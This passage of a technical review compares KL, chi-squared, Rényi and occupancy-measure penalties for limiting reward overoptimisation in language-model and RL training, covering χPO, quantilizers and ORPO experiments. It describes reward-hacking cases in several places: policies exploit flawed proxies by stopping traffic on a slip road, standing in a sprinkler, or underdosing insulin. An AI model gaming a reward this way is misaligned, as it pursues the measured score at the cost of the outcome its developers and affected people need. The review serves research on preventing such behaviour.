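| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% ± 1.6 | 38.0% ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% ± 1.6 | 14.7% ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% ± 2.3 | 3.4% ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% ± 0.8 | 0.5% ± 0.2 |

χPO and DPO perform about equally at the usual setting for DPO, β = 0.05 and one epoch. χPO is much better when training is long or the penalty is weak, though it also lost more than 8 percentage points between one and four epochs at β = 0.05.

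Comparing the methods at the same β favours χPO, because its penalty adds a χ² term to DPO's KL penalty. χPO's policies stayed much closer to the reference in KL, so some of its advantage may come simply from moving less, as with early stopping. A plot of win rate against KL would help to separate this effect from any benefit specific to the χ² term, but the paper plots win rate and KL separately against training time.

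### Obstacles to using the guarantees

The χ² limit is often far too high when errors are light-tailed. If a policy raises a Gaussian error by four standard deviations, its KL divergence is 8 nats, and the KL limit is exactly four standard deviations. Its χ² is about 8.9 million, so the χ² limit is nearly 3,000 standard deviations. For best-of-n, χ² is (n − 1)²/(2n − 1) if no two scores are equal. With n = 1,000, the χ² limit on the rise in average error is 22 standard deviations, while the KL limit is 3.4 for a sub-Gaussian error with the same scale.

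*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) calls the use of χ² with best-of-n ad hoc. It proposes a divergence that counts only the amount by which a policy's probability for an answer exceeds M times the reference probability.

Long answers make the problem worse, because density ratios multiply from token to token. In the earlier example of 57–43 word choices, KL adds up to about 5 nats over 500 tokens. If the choices are independent, χ² is 0.02 per token, but about 6 for a 100-token answer and 16,000 for a 500-token one. The χ² limit on error for the 500-token answer is then 128 standard deviations, which is useless as a guarantee even though each token changes little.

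Such a large χ² is also hard to measure. In the 500-token example, about half of the average density ratio comes from the most extreme 0.1% of the trained policy's answers, so an estimate from 100 answers will usually be far too low.

In their other tasks, Laidlaw and colleagues had to estimate the ratios with a separate network and discarded the most extreme 1% of values at each end to keep training stable. For the policy that makes errors above 1,000 in 1% of its answers, discarding the top 1% would remove every faulty answer, and χ² would appear close to zero. Liu and colleagues found that the network was also undertrained. Some of the resulting policies still reached situations that the reference policy never did, which makes their true χ² infinite.

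The guarantee for χPO contains a factor of e^(2R), where R is the largest possible reward. Raising R from 1 to 5 increases this factor from 7.4 to about 22,000 and multiplies the number of comparisons required by roughly nine million or more. The factor comes from the Bradley–Terry model, in which people choose the better answer 99.3% of the time when the rewards differ by 5 and 99.8% when they differ by 6. Comparisons therefore contain very little information about the size of a large gap.

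Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026) write in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* that every known method that learns only from rankings has this exponential dependence. They prove that the dependence disappears if the data also records roughly how much better the preferred answer is.

Developers also have no reliable way to choose the penalty's strength, β. The best value for χPO depends on the true reward and on the coverage of the policy χPO is compared with, and Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to choose it from data. A default proportional to 1/√n avoids the problem, but the guarantee then weakens in proportion to C* instead of √C*, so it is ten times weaker when C* is 100.

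The correlation r has the same problem. Liu and colleagues tried several values of r and kept the one whose policy had the highest worst-case reward. In their language-model experiment, that value was r = 0.4. But the worst-case reward is calculated from the assumed r, so a high worst-case reward does not show that the assumption was right.

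## Rényi, forward KL and other divergences compared

KL and chi-squared divergence belong to two larger families of measures, all calculated from the density ratio ρ. The measures differ mainly in how much weight they give very large ratios. A measure that gives them little weight cannot limit rare, extreme errors, but giving them a lot of weight makes the measure hard to estimate.

### Two families of divergence

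An f-divergence is the average of some function of the density ratio under the reference policy:

D_f(π‖π₀) = E₀[f(ρ)],

where f is convex and f(1) = 0. The choice f(ρ) = ρ log ρ gives KL(π‖π₀), and (ρ − 1)² gives chi-squared. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, another member, averages the KL divergences from each policy to an equal mixture of the two.

The Rényi divergence of order α, for α above 1, is

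D_α(π‖π₀) = log E₀[ρ^α] / (α − 1).

The Rényi divergence of order α approaches KL as α falls to 1, equals log(1 + χ²) at α = 2, and approaches the logarithm of the largest density ratio as α grows. It never decreases as α rises, so a limit on the divergence at one order also limits it at every lower order.

The table applies these measures to the earlier example, in which a policy moves 1% of its probability to errors that the reference policy makes once in a billion answers.

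| Divergence | f(ρ) | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL, KL(π₀‖π) | −log ρ | 0.010 |
| Total variation | ½ × the absolute value of ρ − 1 | 0.010 |
| Jensen–Shannon | ½[ρ log ρ − (1 + ρ) log((1 + ρ)/2)] | 0.0035 |
| KL, KL(π‖π₀) | ρ log ρ | 0.15 |
| Rényi, order 2 | not an f-divergence | 11.5 |
| Logarithm of the largest ratio | not an f-divergence | 16.1 |

The density ratio ρ is ten million for the faulty answers and 0.99 for all others. The faulty answers contribute their new probability, 1%, times f(ρ)/ρ to an f-divergence. As ρ grows, f(ρ)/ρ tends to 0 for forward KL, 0.5 for total variation and about 0.35 for Jensen–Shannon. *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (Go, Korbak and colleagues, 2023) tabulates these limits, but defines the Jensen–Shannon divergence as twice the usual one. Because the limits are finite, the three measures hardly depend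 on how rare the faulty answers used to be. The forward KL here comes almost entirely from the 1% of probability that ordinary answers lost.

For KL, f(ρ)/ρ is log ρ, which grows slowly but without limit. Rényi divergence of order 2 averages the ratios before taking the logarithm. The average ratio over the trained policy's answers is about 100,000, nearly all of it from the faulty ones, so the divergence is 11.5. If the reference policy made the errors only once in 10³⁰ answers, the first three values would stay the same, but KL would rise to 0.63 and the Rényi divergence to 60.

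### Which errors each measure can limit

A forward KL budget of 0.01 nats lets a policy put 1% of its probability on any output, even one that the reference policy could never produce. If the error has no maximum, the policy's average error is therefore unlimited, even when the error's tail is Gaussian. The same is true for limits on total variation and Jensen–Shannon divergence. Ordinary KL is safer because it allows unlimited average error only when the tail is heavy.

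Rényi divergence can handle heavy tails if its order is high enough. For an error X that is never negative, Hölder's inequality gives

E_π[X] ≤ exp((α − 1)D_α/α) × (E₀[Xᵖ])^(1/p), where p = α/(α − 1).

The limit is useful only if the average of Xᵖ is finite. With the x⁻³ tail used earlier, p must be below 3, so α must be above 1.5. At lower values of α, the construction that Kwa and colleagues used for KL also produces policies with an enormous average error and almost no Rényi divergence. A tail of x⁻¹·⁵ would require α above 3.

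The choice of divergence also changes the best policy. If training maximises E_π[U] − βD_f, the best density ratio ρ satisfies βf′(ρ) = U − λ wherever ρ is positive, with λ chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1. The first four rows of the table are for a penalty of strength β, and the last two are for a budget.

| Measure | Density ratio of the best policy | What the error must satisfy | Ease of estimation |
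|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | β/(λ − U) | Has a maximum | Easy from reference answers |
| Total variation | Answers scoring more than β below the best lose all their probability to the best | Has a maximum | Easy, since no term exceeds 1 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 1/(2 exp(2(λ − U)/β) − 1) | Has a maximum | Easy with answers from both policies |
| KL | Proportional to exp(U/β) | Light upper tail | Easy from the trained policy's answers |
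| Rényi, order α | Proportional to max(0, U − t)^(1/(α−1)) | Finite average of Xᵖ | Hard, and harder at high orders |
| Largest ratio | Constant above a threshold, zero below | Finite average | A sample can miss the largest ratio |

### The best policy under a Rényi budget

Zhang and colleagues derived the Rényi row of the table. The policy discards every answer that scores below a threshold t and weights each remaining answer by a power of the amount by which its score exceeds t. At order 2, this is the same linear reweighting that the chi-squared penalty produces.

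Suppose one answer scores 1 above the threshold and another scores 100 above it. The policy multiplies the second answer's probability by a factor 10,000 times as large as the first's at order 1.5, 100 times as large at order 2, and only 1.7 times as large at order 10. Under exponential tilting with β = 1, it would be about 10⁴³ times as large. The factor's slower growth above the threshold, compared with exponential tilting, limits the influence of extreme scores. Zhang and colleagues credit the truncation, but truncation only removes low-scoring answers.

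If the highest-scoring answers have probability m under the reference policy, a budget of −log m lets the best policy give only those answers, whatever the order of the Rényi divergence. In the three-reply example, that budget is log 10, or 2.30 nats, the same as for KL. With a budget this large, a higher order does not protect against a bounded reward that ranks a bad answer first.

### A bound for heavy tails lighter than power laws

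Zhang and colleagues also limit how far the average score can rise when it has a sub-Weibull tail, meaning that for some K and θ,

P(|X| ≥ x) ≤ 2 exp(−(x/K)^θ).

A Gaussian has θ = 2 and an exponential has θ = 1. Values of θ below 1 allow heavy tails, such as exp(−√x), which has θ = 0.5. Power-law tails are heavier than any of these, so the theorem does not cover them.

The entropy inequality gives no limit for heavy tails, so Zhang and colleagues instead use the inequality

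xy ≤ 2^(1/θ) · x · [log(x + A)]^(1/θ) + exp(y^θ),

which holds for all non-negative x and y if the constant A is large enough. They set x to the density ratio and y to the distance of the score from its reference average, divided by a scale C. They then average over the reference policy's answers. C is chosen so that the last term averages at most 2. The other term is an average over the trained policy's answers of a power of log(ρ + A), and Jensen's inequality bounds it using Rényi divergence. The result is

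E_π[U] − E₀[U] ≤ C(2^(1/θ) · [D_α + c]^(1/θ) + 2),

where c depends only on α and θ. It holds for any order above 1 and equally for the reward error, with the error's own C and θ.

The bound stays positive even when the budget is zero. If D_α is zero, the two policies are identical and the score cannot have changed, but the bound is still C(2^(1/θ) · c^(1/θ) + 2). With the theorem's constants, this is about 335C for θ = 0.5 and order 2.

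For comparison, an error that is equally likely to be positive or negative, with P(|X| > x) = exp(−√x), has scale C = 4 and standard deviation 4.9. A Rényi budget of order 2 is also a chi-squared budget, so the limit σ_X√χ² from the previous section applies too.

| Rényi divergence, order 2 (nats) | Zhang and colleagues' limit | σ_X√χ² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,341 | 0 |
| 1 | 1,649 | 6.4 |
| 8 | 4,702 | 267 |
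| 20 | 13,584 | 107,907 |

The chi-squared limit is smaller up to about 15 nats, and it also covers power laws with finite variance. The new bound is smaller at large divergences because it grows as a power of the divergence instead of exponentially. It mainly shows that any order above 1 prevents unlimited inflation under these tails, and it is of little use for estimating how much error a modest budget allows.

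### Experiments with Rényi penalties

To test the idea, Zhang and colleagues deliberately made a reward heavy-tailed. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO for up to 1,500 steps, using a 0.5-billion-parameter reward model as the proxy and a 1.7-billion-parameter Skywork model as the gold reward. They raised the absolute value of each proxy score to the power κ and kept its sign, with κ set to 1, 6, 8 or 10. With κ = 8, a score of 2 becomes 256 and a score of 0.5 becomes 0.004. The ranking of answers stays the same, but the extreme scores become far larger.

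The experiments covered every whole-number order from 1, which is KL, to 10, and tested the policies every 10 steps on 128 new prompts. Under KL with κ above 1, the gold reward rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from its reference, while the proxy reward generally kept rising. At orders of 2 and above, the gold reward typically rose and then levelled off. The paper shows gold rewards only as curves, so the size of the benefit is hard to state.

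The comparison also favours the higher orders, because β was 1 in every run. Rényi divergence at these orders is never smaller than KL, so the same β gives a stronger penalty. For the one-in-a-billion policy, the order-2 penalty would be 76 times the KL penalty. A KL penalty with a larger β might also have stopped the policy before the collapse, as it did in Coste and colleagues' experiments. Runs at several values of β would separate the effect of the order from the effect of staying closer to the reference policy.

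It is also unclear how much the heavy tail affected the policy. GRPO usually divides each group's scores by their standard deviation. If these runs did so, no answer in a group of four could count as more than 1.73 standard deviations above the group's average, however extreme its score.

A second test added random noise with a heavy Weibull tail to the scores. The gold reward again rose and levelled off, but the reported runs used only Rényi orders 2 to 10, with no KL run for comparison. The noise also averaged zero for every answer, so unlike a real reward error, it gave the policy nothing to exploit on average, though it could make training erratic.

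In the most realistic test, mentioned earlier, a 1.7-billion-parameter policy learned to exploit an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. A separate OpenAssistant reward model provided the gold reward. Under KL, the Skywork score kept rising while the gold reward rose and then fell. At Rényi orders 2 and 4, both rose and then levelled off, and the Skywork scores had a lighter upper tail than under KL, especially at order 4. β was again 1 throughout. The gold model also scored each answer without its prompt, so the gold reward could not measure whether the answer was relevant.

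Zhang and colleagues leave open how to choose the Rényi order. Hölder's inequality suggests a minimum order if the developer knows how heavy the error's tail is, but researchers have so far measured the tails of proxy rewards, not of errors.

### Capping the density ratio

The strictest limit in either family caps the density ratio itself. If no answer becomes more than M times as probable as before, then for any cost c that is never negative,

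E_π[c] = E₀[ρc] ≤ M × E₀[c].

This assumes nothing about the tail except that the average is finite, and it holds for every possible cost at once.

Best-of-n has such a cap built in because its density ratio never exceeds n. For n = 100, the KL divergence is 3.6 nats, the Rényi divergence is 3.9 at order 2 and 4.4 at order 10, and the logarithm of the largest ratio is 4.6. These values are close together because best-of-n spreads the added probability over many high-scoring answers. For the one-in-a-billion policy, the same measures ranged from 0.15 to 16.

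Heavy tails therefore cannot inflate the average score under best-of-n as suddenly as they can under a KL budget. Suppose the true reward is constant, so the winner is the answer with the largest error. With the x⁻³ tail, the winner's average error rises from 1.5 at n = 1 to 6.3 at n = 100 and 29 at n = 10,000. With non-negative errors that have the tail exp(−√x), it rises from 2 to 29 and then 97 over the same values of n. Zhang and colleagues prove that for sub-Weibull scores the rise is at most of order (log n)^(1/θ), which matches the second case. But limiting inflation does not guarantee that the true reward improves, as the earlier results on selection under power-law errors show.

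A quantilizer reaches the cap exactly. It ranks the reference policy's outputs by proxy reward and samples at random from the top fraction q, which is the threshold selection discussed earlier. Every output in the top fraction becomes 1/q times as probable, so the KL divergence and the Rényi divergence of every order equal log(1/q). Jessica Taylor developed the idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) as a safer alternative to agents that maximise a flawed goal, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced it.

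With q = 0.01, the KL divergence is 4.6 nats and the expected cost is at most 100 times the reference policy's. If the reference policy causes a disaster once in a million attempts, the quantilizer causes one at most once in 10,000. Another policy with the same KL divergence could cause one in 38% of attempts.

Among all policies whose density ratio never exceeds 1/q, the quantilizer has the highest average proxy reward, because it gives the maximum ratio to the highest-scoring outputs. If the harm from each output is unknown, no other policy with the same largest ratio can guarantee less harm, because in the worst case all the harm comes from the output whose probability rose by the largest factor.

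The quantilizer's performance depends heavily on q in the earlier example, where 1% of the reference policy's answers are fabrications and the proxy ranks them highest. With q = 0.5, 98% of the quantilizer's answers are correct and 2% are fabrications. The average true reward rises by 0.47, compared with at most 0.16 under exponential tilting. With q = 0.01, every answer is a fabrication.

The guarantee also requires that the cost is never negative. If the cost is the amount by which the proxy overstates the true reward, large positive and negative values can cancel, so the average under the reference policy could be zero even though the quantilizer selects only overrated answers. The reference policy must also be safe enough that 1/q times its expected cost is acceptable.

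For single answers, a developer can keep the same cap by drawing 1,000 answers and choosing at random among the ten highest-scoring ones. The cap is harder to keep over long sequences of decisions. If a quantilizer discards the worst 1% of options at each of 500 tokens, the density ratio of the whole answer can reach 152. If it discards 10%, the ratio can exceed 10²². LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

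### Training with other f-divergences

Early experiments with other f-divergences mostly aimed to keep outputs varied. *Beyond Reverse KL* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) extended DPO to several of them. DPO requires a formula for the reward in terms of the policy. Deriving it directly gives U = βf′(ρZ), where Z is the unknown normalising number. For KL, the logarithm turns Z into an added constant, which cancels, but this does not happen for other divergences. Wang and colleagues instead used a Lagrange multiplier, λ, to make the probabilities sum to 1. This gives U = βf′(ρ) + λ, and λ cancels for forward KL and Jensen–Shannon as well. The method still fails for total variation, for the same reason as for pure chi-squared.

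These versions of DPO change the policy in different ways to fit the same preference. In the earlier example of a 73% preference with β = 0.1, f′(ρ) for the two answers must differ by 10, and ordinary DPO can do this by raising only the preferred answer's probability. With forward KL, f′(ρ) is −1/ρ, which is always below zero, so the policy must also cut the rejected answer to less than a tenth of its reference probability. With the Jensen–Shannon divergence, it must cut it to less than 1/22,000. Neither the forward KL nor the Jensen–Shannon version limits the preferred answer's density ratio, so neither provides the protection that the chi-squared term gives χPO.

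Wang and colleagues found that, of the divergences they compared, ordinary KL gave the best alignment with preferences but the least diverse outputs.

Go and colleagues instead used divergences as training objectives. They fixed a target distribution, such as the exponentially tilted policy, and trained a model to match it by minimising one of four divergences from the target. All four would lead to the same policy if the model could match the target perfectly, but in practice they led to different ones. On a task that rewarded positive sentiment, minimising KL from the policy to the target gave the highest reward, but the resulting policy moved furthest from the original GPT-2 model and produced the least varied text. Forward KL tended to do the opposite across their tasks. Jensen–Shannon gave a good balance in every task they compared this way.

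Training with forward KL was also noisy. In another task, the target was GPT-2's own text restricted to passages containing a particular word. One such word, "Wikileaks", appeared in about 8 of every million samples. At the start of training, a sample containing it therefore has a training signal of 125,000 under forward KL, and any other sample has a signal of zero. The signal for the rare sample is only about 11 under Jensen–Shannon and 0.5 under total variation. Across four such words, forward KL training ended further from the target than the alternatives, even when Go and colleagues measured the distance in forward KL. The differences between divergences persisted when they increased the model size from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters.

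These findings concern how well training reaches a chosen target. They do not show that limiting the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the reference policy would make a faulty reward safer to optimise, and the one-in-a-billion example suggests it would not.

### Learning from new comparisons

In more recent work, Wu and colleagues analyse policies that keep collecting preference data during training. For a broad class of f-divergences, they prove that one algorithm's total shortfall over T rounds of comparisons grows only in proportion to log T, and that the shortfall of a second algorithm's final policy shrinks in proportion to 1/T. The rates are the same for every divergence in the class, but the constants differ.

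The constant in the first result measures how strongly an error in the estimated reward changes an answer's probability. It is the largest value of 1/(ρf″(ρ)) over answers and over the policies considered. For KL, the constant is 1. For forward KL, it equals the largest density ratio, which could be in the thousands. For chi-squared mixed with KL, using f(ρ) = ρ log ρ + (ρ − 1)², it is 1/(1 + 2ρ) at the smallest density ratio. That ratio is never above 1, so the constant lies between 1/3 and 1, and the mixture can improve this part of the bound by at most a factor of three compared with KL.

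In simulations with ten possible actions, the mixture also had a smaller shortfall than KL. But Wu and colleagues measure each shortfall against the best policy under its own penalty, so the two shortfalls relate to different objectives, and a smaller one does not necessarily mean a higher true reward. The theory also assumes that the set of candidate reward models includes the true one, which leaves out the kind of error that causes overoptimisation.

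### Where KL is still the better choice

KL gives the simplest formula for the best policy, and that formula is easy to extend. For example, Viano and colleagues add ratings of how good each answer is to the reward. Under a KL penalty, this multiplies the formula by exp(r̂/β₁), where r̂ is the rating and β₁ sets how much to trust it. The normalising constant still cancels, so the new training loss is DPO's with one extra term.

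KL is also much easier to measure on long answers. In the earlier example with 500 choices between two words, 100 sampled answers give a KL estimate of 4.9 nats with a standard error of 0.3. Rényi divergence of order 2 requires the average density ratio, and the same answers give an estimate of that ratio with a standard error almost ten times its true value. A training run that relied on this estimate would often apply a penalty that was far too weak, and occasionally one that was far too strong.

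Only KL adds up exactly over tokens when each token's divergence depends on the text before it. Suppose both policies choose evenly between two opening words. After one word they behave identically, and after the other they differ by 2 nats. With KL, the divergence of the whole answer is the average, 1 nat. With Rényi divergence of order 2, it is log(½ + ½e²), or 1.43 nats, so averaging the per-token values would understate the total. A developer can therefore monitor a KL limit token by token, but has to check a Rényi limit using the density ratios of whole answers.

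## Measuring divergence over single actions or over the states reached

Unlike a chatbot that gives one answer and finishes, an agent acts many times, and each action affects the situations it faces next. Developers can therefore compare an agent with its reference policy by the actions the two would take in the same situation or by the situations they end up in. Two policies that would take almost the same actions in the same situation can still end up in very different situations.

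### The occupancy measure

Suppose a robot works on a warehouse floor beside an open stairwell. At each time step it either keeps working or moves onto the stairs and falls into the basement, where it stays. While the robot is on the warehouse floor, its probability of moving onto the stairs at each time step is 1 in 100,000 under the reference policy and 1 in 100 under the trained policy.

The occupancy measure describes how often a policy visits each state s and takes each action a over a whole run:

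μ_π(s,a) = (1 − γ) E_π[Σₜ γᵗ · 1(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)].

The last factor is 1 if the agent is in state s and takes action a at step t, and 0 otherwise. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight, and 1 − γ makes the measure sum to 1. Discounting has the same effect as ending the run with probability 1 − γ after each step, so γ = 0.999 corresponds to runs of 1,000 steps on average.

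| | Reference policy | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of falling at each step | 0.001% | 1% |
| Chance of falling within 1,000 steps | 1.0% | 99.996% |
| Occupancy of the floor (γ = 0.999) | 99.0% | 9.1% |
| Occupancy of the basement (γ = 0.999) | 1.0% | 90.9% |

While the robot is on the floor, the KL divergence between the two policies' actions is 0.059 nats per step. In the basement it has no choices, so the average over the run is only 0.0054 nats per step. The KL divergence between the policies' occupancy measures is 3.9 nats, and the χ² divergence is about 83.

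Action-level KL can also be large when the outcome doesn't change. Suppose the robot picks up boxes with each hand equally often, and training makes it always use its right hand. The action-level KL is 0.69 nats per step, or 693 nats over 1,000 steps, but the same boxes arrive in the same places.

Part of the contrast in the stairwell example comes from averaging. With the same discounting, the action-level KL adds up to 5.4 nats over the run, which is more than the occupancy KL. This is always so. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) notes that, without discounting, the action-level KLs add up to the KL between whole paths, just as per-token KLs do for a text. The environment's transition probabilities are the same for both policies, so they cancel. Seeing only where a path has got to cannot make two policies easier to tell apart than seeing the whole path. Averaging over the steps gives

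KL(μ_π‖μ_π₀) ≤ E_π[Σₜ γᵗ KL(π(·|sₜ)‖π₀(·|sₜ))].

A tight KL budget on the whole run therefore limits how far the states can shift, but it also rules out harmless changes, such as always using the right hand.

### Why chatbots are a special case

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the two comparisons agree for a chatbot that gives a single answer. If the whole answer counts as one action, the only state is the prompt, and the policy does not affect which prompts it receives. The prompt's probability therefore cancels in the ratio of occupancy measures, and every f-divergence has the same value whether it is computed over actions or over occupancy measures. If each token counts as an action, the state is the text so far, and only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text. The state therefore determines the whole path, so the inequality above becomes an equality, though this second result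 covers only KL.

Agents that use tools alternate between writing text and reading what the tools return. *TRACE* (2026) describes a common training objective for them, which subtracts a KL penalty from the reward for the complete run. Training adjusts only the probabilities of the agent's own tokens, because the environment produces the tool outputs.

Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two comparisons to differ for such agents, since environments can respond randomly and several sequences of actions can lead to the same state. That depends on what counts as a state. If the state is the full transcript, including tool outputs, it identifies the sequence of actions, so the two KL divergences agree even when the outputs are random. They differ if the state is the condition of the outside world. For example, many different sequences of commands can delete the same database. An occupancy measure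 over the database's condition treats them all as one outcome, while an action-level penalty depends on which commands the agent used.

### Why an action-level limit cannot guarantee improvement

The earlier guarantee for correlated proxies holds for tasks with many steps if χ² compares occupancy measures. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no action-level penalty gives the same guarantee. Their result covers any penalty that is an increasing function of an f-divergence between action distributions, averaged over the run. For every such penalty and every correlation r between 0 and 1, there is a task in which some policy raises the penalised proxy reward but earns less true reward than the reference policy.

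The task has four states. The agent can never leave the first two, where the proxy and the true reward are both 1 in one state and both −1 in the other. In the third state the true reward is 1 and the proxy is −1, and in the fourth these values are reversed. The only possible move is from the third state to the fourth. The reference policy makes this move with probability 1 − γ at each step, and the harmful policy doubles that probability. The table shows the results for r = 0.6.

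| Average run length | Chance of moving at each step | Average action-level KL per step | Total KL over the run | Change in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% → 20% | 0.0030 | 0.030 | −0.064 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% → 0.2% | 0.000026 | 0.026 | −0.067 |
| 100,000 | 0.001% → 0.002% | 0.00000026 | 0.026 | −0.067 |

The proxy reward rises by as much as the true reward falls. As runs get longer, the average divergence goes to zero while the harm stays the same, so a penalty on that average with any fixed weight eventually becomes smaller than the proxy gain. The occupancy χ² in the long runs is 0.022, which gives a penalty of 0.119 when r = 0.6. This exceeds the proxy gain of 0.067, so a developer who used the occupancy guarantee would keep the reference policy.

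In this proof, the run length is chosen after the penalty function, so the theorem rules out only a single action-level penalty that works for every task. A developer could still scale the penalty to the length of a known task, and the total KL in the table hardly changes as the runs get longer.

### Estimating occupancy with a discriminator

A developer can compute action probabilities directly from the model, but nobody has a formula for how often a policy reaches each state in a complex environment. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the ratio of the two policies' occupancy measures with a discriminator, a network trained to tell which policy a state–action pair came from, using equal numbers of pairs from each. Its output, d(s,a), is the log-odds that the pair came from the trained policy. For a perfect discriminator, this equals the logarithm of the occupancy ratio. In the stairwell example,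 the basement makes up 90.9% of the trained policy's samples and 1.0% of the other's, so the correct output is about log 92, or 4.5.

Averaging d over the trained policy's samples gives the occupancy KL, and averaging eᵈ − 1 gives χ². Their algorithm, occupancy-regularized policy optimization (ORPO), then runs PPO with the adjusted reward

U(s,a) − (λ/√χ²) · exp(d(s,a)),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The second term comes from differentiating λ√χ², since a small increase in the occupancy of a state–action pair raises √χ² in proportion to the pair's ratio. In the stairwell example, each step in the basement costs about 10λ and each step on the floor about 0.01λ. For a KL penalty, the adjusted reward is U − λd. Each round collects new runs from both policies, updates the discriminator, adjusts the rewards and then updates the policy.

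In a glucose-control task, the discriminator's outputs closely matched the exact log ratios, but training failed with numerical errors when the team removed the cap on the penalty term. Liu and colleagues found ORPO's discriminator undertrained and gave it many more updates per round. The resulting policies spent much less time in states that the reference policy never visits. In two tasks, they detected no such visits under any policy, but they warn that the network may have missed rare events. One part of their error bound shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving it takes 16 times as much data.

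### Four tasks beyond chatbots

Laidlaw and colleagues tested ORPO in four simulated tasks, each with a proxy that a policy could exploit:

- In traffic control, the proxy is average speed and the true reward depends on commuting time. A self-driving car can exploit the proxy by stopping on a motorway slip road, which holds back the cars behind it and lets the main traffic move freely.
- In pandemic control, the proxy leaves out the political cost of lockdowns.
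- In glucose control, the policy gives insulin to a simulated diabetes patient. The proxy is the cost of treatment, and the true reward measures the risk to the patient's health.
- In a small gridworld, a robot waters tomatoes. It can also stand in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear to be watered.

The reference policies in the first three tasks imitate existing behaviour, such as a standard model of human driving. The table shows the median true reward over five random seeds, with each penalty at its best strength. "State" penalties compare only how often the policies visit each state, which is enough for the guarantee if the rewards do not depend on the action.

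| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Action-level KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| Action-level χ² | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
| State KL | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | 7.07 |
| State χ² | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | 9.07 |
| State–action KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 |
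| State–action χ² | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

Glucose control gives the clearest evidence for occupancy penalties. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the reference in its actions, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. No policy trained with an action-level penalty beat the reference policy, at any penalty strength. The state–action χ² penalty closed 86% of the gap between the reference policy and a policy trained on the true reward. In the pandemic task, the best penalty closed only 21% of the corresponding gap.

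The advantage is smaller in traffic control, where action-level penalties already worked well and did much better than the state χ² penalty. The median for state KL does not show a failure that is visible in the spread of the results. The standard deviation was 22.6, about what one collapsed run in five would produce.

The choice between KL and χ² mattered less than the choice between actions and occupancy in the glucose and pandemic tasks. State–action χ² beat state–action KL in all four tasks, but only by 1.3 in glucose control, where each had a standard deviation of about 0.5. In that task, both beat the reference policy at three strengths spanning a factor of five, so χ² was no easier to tune. State KL had a better median than state χ² in the pandemic and traffic tasks. At the action level, KL was slightly ahead in three of the four tasks, though the differences were within the spread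 between seeds. The table also understates KL in the tomato task, where the full results include medians of 7.62 for state KL and 7.32 for state–action KL at another strength. These are still well below the χ² figures.

KL is still weak against heavy-tailed errors when measured over occupancy instead of actions, because it still depends on the logarithm of a ratio. If an agent can reach states that the reference policy almost never visits and where the proxy reward has enormous errors, it can spend a small share of its time there while adding little to occupancy KL. Occupancy χ² would be very large, but a discriminator would probably have no reference samples from those states, so its estimate of either divergence could be badly wrong.

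### A test of whether any penalty strength could work

An occupancy penalty can prevent reward hacking but also block the improvement developers want. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) tested for this problem by training three policies in each of four gridworlds. The frozen policy learned in a safe version of the task, where the exploit was impossible, and then stopped learning. The hacking policy learned from the observed reward in the full task, and the desired policy learned from the true reward.

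They then scored each policy by its observed reward J minus λ times the divergence D between its occupancy measure and the frozen policy's, using either KL or √χ². They asked whether any positive λ would rank the desired policy above both of the others. It beats the frozen policy if

λ < (J_desired − J_frozen) / D_desired.

If the hacking policy is further from the frozen one than the desired policy is, the desired policy beats it when

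λ > (J_hacking − J_desired) / (D_hacking − D_desired).

For example, suppose the observed rewards are 10 for the frozen policy, 14 for the desired one and 50 for the hacking one. If the divergences are 1 for the desired policy and 3 for the hacking one, λ would have to be both below 4 and above 18. With the desired policy's divergence still at 1, a suitable λ exists only if the hacking policy's divergence is more than 10.

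Since the trained networks only estimate the value of each action, the team turned them into policies in two ways. Softmax policies choose actions with higher estimated values more often, while ε-greedy policies choose a random action with 5% probability and otherwise take the action with the highest estimated value. The team estimated the rewards and occupancy measures from 1,000 runs. The table shows the share of ten seeds for which a suitable λ existed.

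| Policies | Divergence | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | √χ² | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Softmax | KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| ε-greedy | √χ² | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| ε-greedy | KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

No λ worked for any seed in 9 of the 16 combinations. The results also depend heavily on how the team built the policies. Changing the method moves Box Moving from 0% to 60% and Absent Supervisor from 100% to 40%.

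The test compares three fixed policies and trains none with ORPO. Training could find a fourth policy that avoids the exploit and improves on the frozen policy without matching the desired one, and Laidlaw and colleagues would count that as a success. Even with a suitable λ, training could fail, because some other policy might score higher than all three.

The two groups also got different results on versions of the tomato task, and their reference policies probably explain much of the difference. Laidlaw and colleagues trained their reference policy on the true reward and then made 10% of its actions random, so it was already close to a good policy. The other group used a frozen policy trained on a different version of the task. Occupancy penalties work best when the improvement developers want is much closer to the reference policy than the exploit is.

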